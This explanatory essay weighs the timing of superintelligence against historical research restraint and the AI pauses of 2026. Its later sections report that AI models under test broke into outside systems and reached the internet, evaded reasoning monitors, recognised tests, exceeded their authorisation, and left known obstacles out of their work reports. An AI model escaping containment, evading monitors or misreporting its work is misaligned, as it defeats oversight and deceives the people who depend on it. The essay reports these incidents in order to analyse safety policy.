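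Another assumption is that governments respond sensibly to danger. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and will do so however rich they become. Nuclear powers are far richer than in 1950 and still have their weapons. We may also be unable to correct a mistake with AI later. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, in which case a richer society could no longer make itself safe by spending more.

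In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took this to mean that slowing down is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. But according to a passage the newsletter quotes, faster growth increases one-off risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Finding out whether AI development meets this condition requires evidence from outside the model. It could happen if companies racing each other cut their testing short.

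### Is the future long and good enough?

Bostrom's claim that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years assumes that humanity's future will last a billion years. If humanity instead faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year forever, its future lasts 1,000 years on average, and one percentage point of risk is worth only ten years of delay. People who expect a high risk of extinction in every coming century therefore have less reason to make sacrifices for the distant future, because they think humanity is unlikely to reach it.

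The answer depends on whether the present danger is temporary. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert that we live in a passing "time of perils" without defending the claim strongly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it has been defended surprisingly little, and they offer a reason to believe it, which is that safety is a luxury people will give up more consumption for as they get richer. Their model shows how the danger could fall, given wise policy, but provides no evidence that the danger will fall.

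Superintelligence could also end the period of danger by protecting humanity from all other threats. Thorstad is sceptical of this too, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the expectation of AI quickly improving itself far beyond human intelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic this year is some evidence against his view, though a faster year or two does not show that the acceleration will continue. His doubt also gives some reason to think AI is less dangerous, because an AI too weak to protect humanity might be too weak to destroy it.

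Discounting is another way to give future generations less weight. Economists often discount by 3 to 5 percent a year, which is reasonable for money. But Leigh points out that at 5 percent, one life today would be worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Few people would accept that, so conventional discounting is a poor reason to ignore future generations. A better reason is the person-affecting view that nobody is harmed by never being born, though philosophers still disagree about it.

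A long future could also be bad. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could surely provide minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to provide them, just as rich societies today keep billions of animals in poor conditions. Leigh mentions the view that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, so humanity's survival might matter to them mainly because people could one day help. If the future were as likely to be terrible as wonderful, preventing extinction would have little expected value on the impersonal view, and the answer would depend on the interests of living people.

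Finally, the calculation depends on who counts as a future generation. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include machines. Growiec and Prettner count only human welfare. Suppose machines that killed everyone would have a 50 percent chance of building a civilisation as valuable as the one people would have built. On the impersonal view, the expected loss from a failed launch is then half as large, so the acceptable risk rises from 1 to 2 percent and the wait shortens from 39 years to 32. Someone certain that the machines' civilisation would be just as valuable would see no reason to wait.

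This is a weak basis for taking more risk, because nobody knows how to test whether a machine has experiences, and an AI that didn't do what its makers intended might fill the galaxy with things that feel nothing. But people who rely on Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives a second already assume that minds in computers can matter, so they would need another reason to exclude the machines, such as doubt about what those machines would value.

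## What restraint on research is possible, and how has it fared?

The calculations of how long to wait for superintelligence assume that people can hold back a line of research once they decide to. Scientists and governments have tried many times, by means ranging from renouncing a weapon for good to withholding grants for a few years. Joy placed his hopes in the strongest method, relinquishment, and cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a "shining example."

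### Giving up biological weapons

During and after the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had large programmes to turn diseases into weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson believed that the American programme endangered Americans more than their enemies, because the US government would hardly ever want to use such weapons and terrorists might get hold of them. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalls in The New York Review of Books that Meselson happened to be a friend and neighbour of Henry Kissinger, who became national security adviser to President Nixon. Meselson persuaded Kissinger, and Kissinger persuaded Nixon. In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would end the programme and destroy its stockpile. He needed neither a treaty nor a vote in the Senate to do so.

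Joy thought the reasoning behind this decision was sound. Creating such weapons takes enormous effort but copying them is easy, so a country that develops them may end up arming its enemies. Nixon also gave up very little, because he still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are slow and hard to control on a battlefield.

In 1972 the three powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Most other countries later joined. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. The Soviet government decided to build a large programme at about the time Nixon ended the American one, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under civilian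 cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The West learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Joy wanted whistleblowers to help enforce relinquishment, but the Soviet case suggests they may achieve little in a police state. If each of 50 institutes had had a 1 percent chance per year of producing someone who exposed the programme, it would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of staying secret from 1972 to 1989, so the real chance per institute must have been far lower. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

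In the late 1960s the United States ran a disinformation campaign which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a sham. Soviet designers also seem to have used American documents declassified in the 1970s. The United States reclassified many such documents in 2001, long after copies had spread.

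Since 1991 diplomats have tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention. This is difficult partly because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement, saying it would not improve compliance and could hurt American security and commercial interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an American government report still accused Russia of running an offensive programme. By September 2026, negotiators had five days left to agree on proposals about verification and six other subjects for a conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

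Dyson thinks the world is far better off with the convention, because without it nobody would have legal grounds to complain about a weapons programme. Those grounds are less useful against Russia, since complaints go to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. But the American renunciation did not depend on Soviet honesty. If Meselson was right, the United States was safer without these weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so its cheating gave the United States no reason to start again. Few technologies are like this, because a country that gives up something useful usually loses more if its rivals keep it.

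### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied to him in October 2000 in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real and that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of the answer, but he rejected giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. He argued that many projects with different aims were making things smaller, so there was no central effort that could be stopped. The same knowledge also brought both benefits and dangers, and he would not tell cancer patients that researchers had cancelled all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He expected a broad ban to push the work underground and leave deadly expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists.

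Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids only narrow and especially dangerous lines of work. Under one guideline, nanotechnologists would give up devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Under another, a machine could copy itself only with instructions from a secure central server, so whoever ran the server could stop the copying. For other dangers he relied on regulators, surveillance and technical defences. His test case was the computer virus. He estimated that viruses did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good.

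The Soviet programme supports Kurzweil's warning that forbidden work can continue in secret, but it took a superpower to hide work on that scale. A small group would find it far harder to hide work that requires large facilities. The comparison with computer viruses is weaker, because people improved their defences after many attacks that did limited damage. Kurzweil expected a much stronger response to anything lethal, but that response might come too late. His best argument is for a narrow ban, which leaves most researchers with other work to do and most patients with hope of a treatment, so fewer people have a reason to break it.

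Joy was closer to this position than his essay suggests. In a later Washington Post article, which Dyson quotes, he listed five measures, and relinquishment was only the last. The others were an oath, an international body to examine new technologies, stricter liability backed by insurance, and international control of dangerous knowledge.

### Refusing to begin

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb wanted to stop a weapon before anyone knew how to build it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission met under Oppenheimer to consider a crash programme. All eight members present opposed it. Six wrote that the United States should never produce such a bomb, because its destructive power had no limit and it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting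 other countries to pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country that broke it would have to test the bomb and others would probably detect the test.

President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. When he asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, his advisers said yes, and he concluded that he had no choice. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and one comparable to the American design in 1955.

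American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviets from building a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. But Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. It had a large lead in ordinary atomic bombs, including very powerful ones, and could have caught up quickly if the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb first. Both men may be right. The proposal was unlikely to succeed, but on York's account the United States would have risked little by trying it.

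Biologists are now trying to stop another technology before it exists. Many molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each basic type. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against making "mirror bacteria" from the opposite forms. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

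The group asked researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed it to be safe. It would still allow research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce. This is close to what Kurzweil proposed.

In 2026 the restraint still depends mainly on the cooperation of scientists and funders. Researchers disagree about which work it should cover. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help to produce drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The warning has not yet faced a hard test, because the scientists who issued it thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and nobody has had to abandon one that was nearly finished.

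### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire a dangerous gene and escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they had assessed the hazards. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses.

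Scientists complied, as far as anyone knows. The letter covered only some gene-splicing experiments, and the meeting that replaced the moratorium took place seven months later, though Dyson remembers a ten-month halt to all of them. About 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work required sealed facilities and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside. They put off the most dangerous experiments.

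In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. The moratorium did little to slow research. Researchers produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and it reached patients in 1982.

Dyson observed that these experiments had caused no serious health hazard in 25 years, and he credited the guidelines. But the record would look the same if the experiments had never been very dangerous. James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, later regretted signing the letter because he thought this was the case. Still, nobody knew in 1974 how great the danger was, and a short delay was a way to find out without losing much. The moratorium also had a definite purpose, to give scientists time to work out safety rules, and it ended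 when they had done so.

The moratorium was unusually easy to keep. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on the same public funders. Genentech, the first major company in the field, did not yet exist. Academic scientists also had little to gain from breaking it in secret, because they earn their reputations by publishing.

### Dyson's defence of free inquiry

Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, where the organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position. He accepted that the new technologies were dangerous but opposed censoring research. He compared the fear of engineered microbes to the fear of corrupting books in seventeenth-century England, where religious doctrines had helped to cause real wars. In *Areopagitica*, his 1644 speech against the licensing of books, the poet John Milton accepted that books could do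 great harm, but wanted the state to watch them closely and "thereafter" punish those that did. Dyson thought "thereafter" was the important word and that the same rule should apply to experiments. But the rule would not work for an experiment that caused extinction, because nobody would be left to punish the culprits and change the laws, as there was after the wars of Milton's time.

Dyson's favourite example also goes against his rule. He called the gene-splicing moratorium "a shining example of responsible citizenship", although it stopped experiments before they had harmed anyone. He seems to have objected less to stopping research in advance than to governments doing it. He had good reason, since officials may suppress research because it embarrasses them, and they usually understand it less well than the scientists do. But voluntary restraint works only while nearly everyone who can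 do the research agrees to it.

### The first gene-edited children

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. The statement was not legally binding. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV.

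He Jiankui's experiment did not even meet a pressing medical need, because doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was doing. Some had advised him against it, but none had made it public. The public found out because a journalist discovered the trial's registration and because He Jiankui wanted recognition.

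The norm survived and became stricter. China made such work a crime, and in a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it and none that expressly permitted it. No further births have been confirmed since the three from He's experiment. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, so few need editing to have a healthy child. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If companies learn to offer parents taller or cleverer children, screening will no longer be an adequate substitute, and the norm will be harder to keep.

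### Stopping the money

A government that pays for research can pause it without banning it. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at American laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. Supporters hoped to learn from this research how pandemics begin, but critics thought an accident could cause one. Officials told about 20 existing projects to stop, then exempted roughly half of them.

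The pause ended in December 2017, when a review panel began weighing the risks and benefits of individual proposals. In its first years the panel considered only a handful, because the funding agencies decided which ones to send to it. Deciding what the rules covered had also been a problem during the pause. In 2016 NIH allowed a project involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology to continue, having judged that it fell outside the definition, and people still dispute that decision.

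In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second pause. The order ended American funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. They had 120 days to do so but missed the deadline. A pause that lasts until a new policy is written can go on much longer than intended, and meanwhile scientists may not know which of their experiments it covers.

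Funding pauses are easy to impose and check because officials already read the grant proposals. But a pause binds only researchers who need that funding. Neither American pause could stop a foreign government or a private company from paying for the same experiments.

### When caution cost lives

Restraint can also succeed and do harm. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany sped up its phase-out of nuclear power. It had shut ten of its 17 reactors by 2017 and closed the last three in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used data on power plants to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal had replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed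 about 1,100 people a year.

They estimated that this harm far outweighed the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. The total cost was lower in the version published in 2022, but deaths from pollution still made up most of it. They assumed that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors open. Supporters of the phase-out could reply that it helped create the political will for renewable energy. If so, fewer deaths could be blamed on the decision, but Germany could also have closed its coal plants first.

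Golden rice is a less clear case. In 2000 scientists led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported that they had modified rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. Environmental groups campaigned against the crop, and no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024, citing the precautionary principle.

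The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing golden rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. The estimate probably overstates the harm caused by caution. The first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene, and the anthropologists Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover found that breeders were still struggling to make later versions yield as much as ordinary rice. Vitamin supplements also reach many of the same children. Even so, regulators demanded far more evidence of safety than they do for conventionally bred crops, and this must account for some of the delay.

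Neither of these technologies threatened human extinction, but both support Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. Opponents could easily imagine the dangers of the technology, while nobody could identify the people who died for lack of it.

### When does restraint hold?

Restraint has usually lasted when few people could do the work, there was little money in it, others could see violations, and people had another way to get most of what they wanted. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each case met these conditions.

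| Case | Few actors | Little commercial value | Visible violations | Good substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | At first | Yes | No | Yes, nuclear weapons | US stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes, tests | Partly, large atomic bombs | Both powers built it |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | So far | Partly | Yes, mirror molecules | Holding, barely tested |
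| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | At the time | Mostly | Partly, other experiments | Held until rules were ready |
| Heritable gene editing | No | So far | Partly | Usually, embryo screening | One known breach |
| Gain-of-function funding | Yes | Yes | Yes, for US grants | Partly, safer research | Held for US grants, with exemptions |
| German nuclear power | Yes | No | Yes | Poor, often coal | Held, at a cost in lives |
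| Golden rice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, supplements | Long delay, probably harmful |
| Leading AI models | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Undecided |

Eight cases are too few to prove what makes restraint work, and the hydrogen bomb shows that the conditions are not enough. It met nearly all of them, but restraint failed because Truman feared a Soviet bomb more than he trusted a pledge. The conditions also don't indicate whether restraint is wise. Golden rice met most of them, which made it easy to hold back whether or not it was dangerous.

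AI fails the condition about money, because companies expect enormous profits from it. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a government can close a valuable industry, but German voters had opposed nuclear power for decades and the country could buy energy elsewhere.

AI partly meets the other three conditions. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they depend on a small number of chipmakers. Their largest data centres are impossible to hide, but an outsider cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Joy expected this difficulty, writing that verification becomes harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, and that nuclear technology had been easier to control because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate. As a substitute for developing more capable models, people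 could keep using existing ones and build specialised ones for medicine. This might provide many of the benefits, but it would not satisfy a government or a company that wants to be ahead of its rivals.

A narrow restriction would meet the conditions better than a ban on AI research. If governments forbade only training runs above a certain size, for example, the rule would affect few companies and inspectors would know which buildings to visit. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. As they do, more people could break the rule and inspectors would find it harder to catch them, so a limit that works at first would have to become stricter over time.

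## How can a risky technology be built and released in cautious steps?

Developers who do not intend to stop can still choose what to build first, what evidence to require before the next step, and who gets early access to a new system. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they work roughly this way. Several times in 2026, they had to decide whether to keep doing so when it meant giving something up.

### Building the protection first

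In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom suggested speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. He called this differential technological development. It changes the order of progress without giving it up. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it exists before the disease does.

Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders in 2022. They pointed out that one technology can lower the risk from another by making it safer, as better containment does for a laboratory. It can also defend people against the harm, or replace the dangerous technology, as solar power can replace coal. Many of these technologies are useful anyway, so a funder who doubts that the danger will arrive may still want to pay for them.

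Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version in 2023 that he calls d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He wants to speed up work on protective technologies such as cleaner indoor air, software that is hard to break into, and ways of checking information that don't rely on a central authority. Mostly he would help defence catch up without ordering anyone to stop. This makes the idea easy to support, and it avoids giving a committee the power to decide which technologies are dangerous. But if nobody slows the dangerous work, defenders who start behind may not catch up.

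It is also hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The company says this is typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. But an attacker with the same tools needs only one flaw that the owner has not fixed. Training AI models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

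AI may make defences lag further behind threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as computational biology, much more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. If so, someone could design a dangerous microbe much faster than today, while a vaccine would still have to go through clinical trials. Institutions would lag too. If technology advanced ten times faster, the paper suggests, it would be like living through today's rate of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Slow protective work therefore has to start before anyone can be sure that it is necessary.

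### Thresholds and safety cases

Developers also need a way to tell when a model needs stronger safeguards. Many use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said in advance that they will strengthen safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards while it is still developing the model.

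Thresholds let people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended such commitments even though many were vague and poorly justified. He compared them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases to find its flaws. Rigorous methods like those of the nuclear industry could take decades to develop for AI. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the open questions. This standard is reasonable for a young field, but it could give a company credit for a revision that demands less of it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

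A threshold also has to leave room for progress between tests. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will more than triple between tests held six months apart, so the threshold would have to be less than a third of the dangerous level.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to convince a reviewer before going ahead. A safety case is meant to show that the safeguards are good enough, which even a well-placed threshold does not do. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

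The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. As models improve, this stops being true, and the developer has to argue either that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm or that the model would not try. Both arguments have become harder to make. In the system card, or risk report, released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to the system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

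A safety case can be a formality, so it needs a reviewer who is able and willing to reject it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

### Releasing a system in stages

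Early users can reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 10 percent chance of revealing the failure, but 100,000 uses by early customers will almost certainly reveal it. OpenAI worried about misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it released the model in four steps during 2019, starting with the smallest version. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

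In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to some cybersecurity customers and later to other paying customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. Letting defenders use a model before potential attackers get it is a small example of differential development.

Releasing a system in steps works only if the developer can withdraw it, which is impossible once anyone can download it. It also doesn't address dangers that arise before release. In July, for example, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that approved releases of models above a certain capability, but OpenAI explained that the board did not handle earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model.

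### When is another month of delay worth it?

A developer who has stopped at a threshold still has to decide how long to wait. The economist Li Gan gives a rule for this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It uses the idea of hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Another month of delay makes people safer if

m × A > w

Here A is the total hazard over the remaining months of development, m is the share of A that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of spending another month with the current model. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile when what researchers learn removes more hazard than the wait adds.

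Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, AI that can do all software engineering develops within 18 months into AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A total hazard of H gives a probability of losing control of 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. Suppose a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard, and the starting model carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month. Adding a month of research at the start is clearly worthwhile, because it removes about 0.12 of the later hazard and adds only 0.00235.

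After a year of such research, the hazard ahead falls to about 0.49, and the wait adds about 0.02. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the 8.3 percent to match the AI Futures Project's earlier guess that a system of safety cases would bring the risk down to 40 percent, so the result is not evidence that a year's pause would have that effect.

The advice to pause early is much more robust than the numbers behind it. At the start of the period, a month's pause would still be worthwhile if research were almost fifty times less productive. The advice also doesn't depend on the risk being 75 percent. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent, the danger ahead and the danger of waiting would shrink together, and the same year's pause would cut the risk to about 1.9 percent.

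The same rule shows why a late pause can do more harm than good. If the hazard still ahead is 0.5 and the current model adds 0.1 for each month it is in use, pausing for another month of research removes only about 0.04 of the hazard ahead. The developer would do better to make the current model safer, or take it out of use, than just to stop building the next one.

The rule compares only risks of catastrophe. It leaves out the people who die while waiting for new medicines, who were central to Bostrom's two-phase pause. It also assumes that no rival overtakes the developer.

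Growing computing power complicates the rule, because the formula assumes that a pause doesn't change how development continues afterwards. In Gan's scenario a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. If the developer again puts half of this into building stronger models, it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, and people spend less time exposed to each dangerous model. A year's pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. After about the thirteenth month, a pause in which researchers learn nothing raises the risk.

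This result assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If rapid advances are more dangerous, for instance because testers have less time, a pause could backfire, because the chips that pile up during it would allow faster advances afterward. The developer could avoid this by resuming at the old pace, which would now take an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest could go to safety research or to customers.

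In the most cautious plan Gan examines, the developer does nothing but safety research for a year, then resumes development at the old pace and puts all its spare computing power into safety. With the fitted numbers, this plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. But customers get no service for two and a half years, which no company with competitors would accept voluntarily.

A promise to wait until the risk is low enough also sets no fixed length for the wait. Gan considers a limit of about 1.6 percent a month on each company's hazard. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the limit delays development by 12 months. If it is half as productive, the delay is 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a company that makes such a promise does not know how long it will have to wait.

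### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if the safety measures they required were not ready. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

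The change fits Anthropic's view that the most careful developer should reach superintelligence first, since a halt could prevent that. But Anthropic already held this view in 2023, and competition was no surprise. It made the promise when a halt seemed far off, and withdrew it as models were becoming capable enough for the promise to matter.

Outsiders can learn more from published plans and reports than from a promise alone. But Anthropic's old pledge had a condition that did not depend on anyone else's progress. Under the new pledge, Anthropic must judge both whether its safeguards are adequate and whether its lead is significant.

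### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work within months.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Models under test broke into Hugging Face | Some model development | Other development | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Models entered outside systems during tests | Some training and outside cybersecurity tests | Other training | Several weeks |
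| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Existing products, security tests | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its instructions | Public release | Work on later models | Cancelled, successor released nearly two months later |
| Anthropic, November | The company's own higher standard | First stage of training its next model | Smaller research projects, new releases | At least six weeks |

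The summer pauses were a response to harm that had already happened. Anthropic's pause covered its riskier training exercises, as the company explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to Fortune (2026), both companies arranged for METR, an outside group, to review the incidents. Fortune also quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but hoped companies would act "proactively" next time.

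OpenAI's second pause began in September and lasted 11 days, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI added that no agent had found an easy way out that also concealed its activity from monitors. It repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

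OpenAI publicly announced the restart three weeks later. The day before, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

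OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because the product was nearly finished. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders could see that the model was never released, but they could not check OpenAI's reasons.

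GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The company also says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The published comparison is with the older GPT-6, so the new model may still be an improvement on the cancelled one, but the result suggests that OpenAI had only partly solved the problem.

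### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, making up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

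Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but safety and security work may go ahead (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). This gives people some time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. However, two weeks is very little time, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

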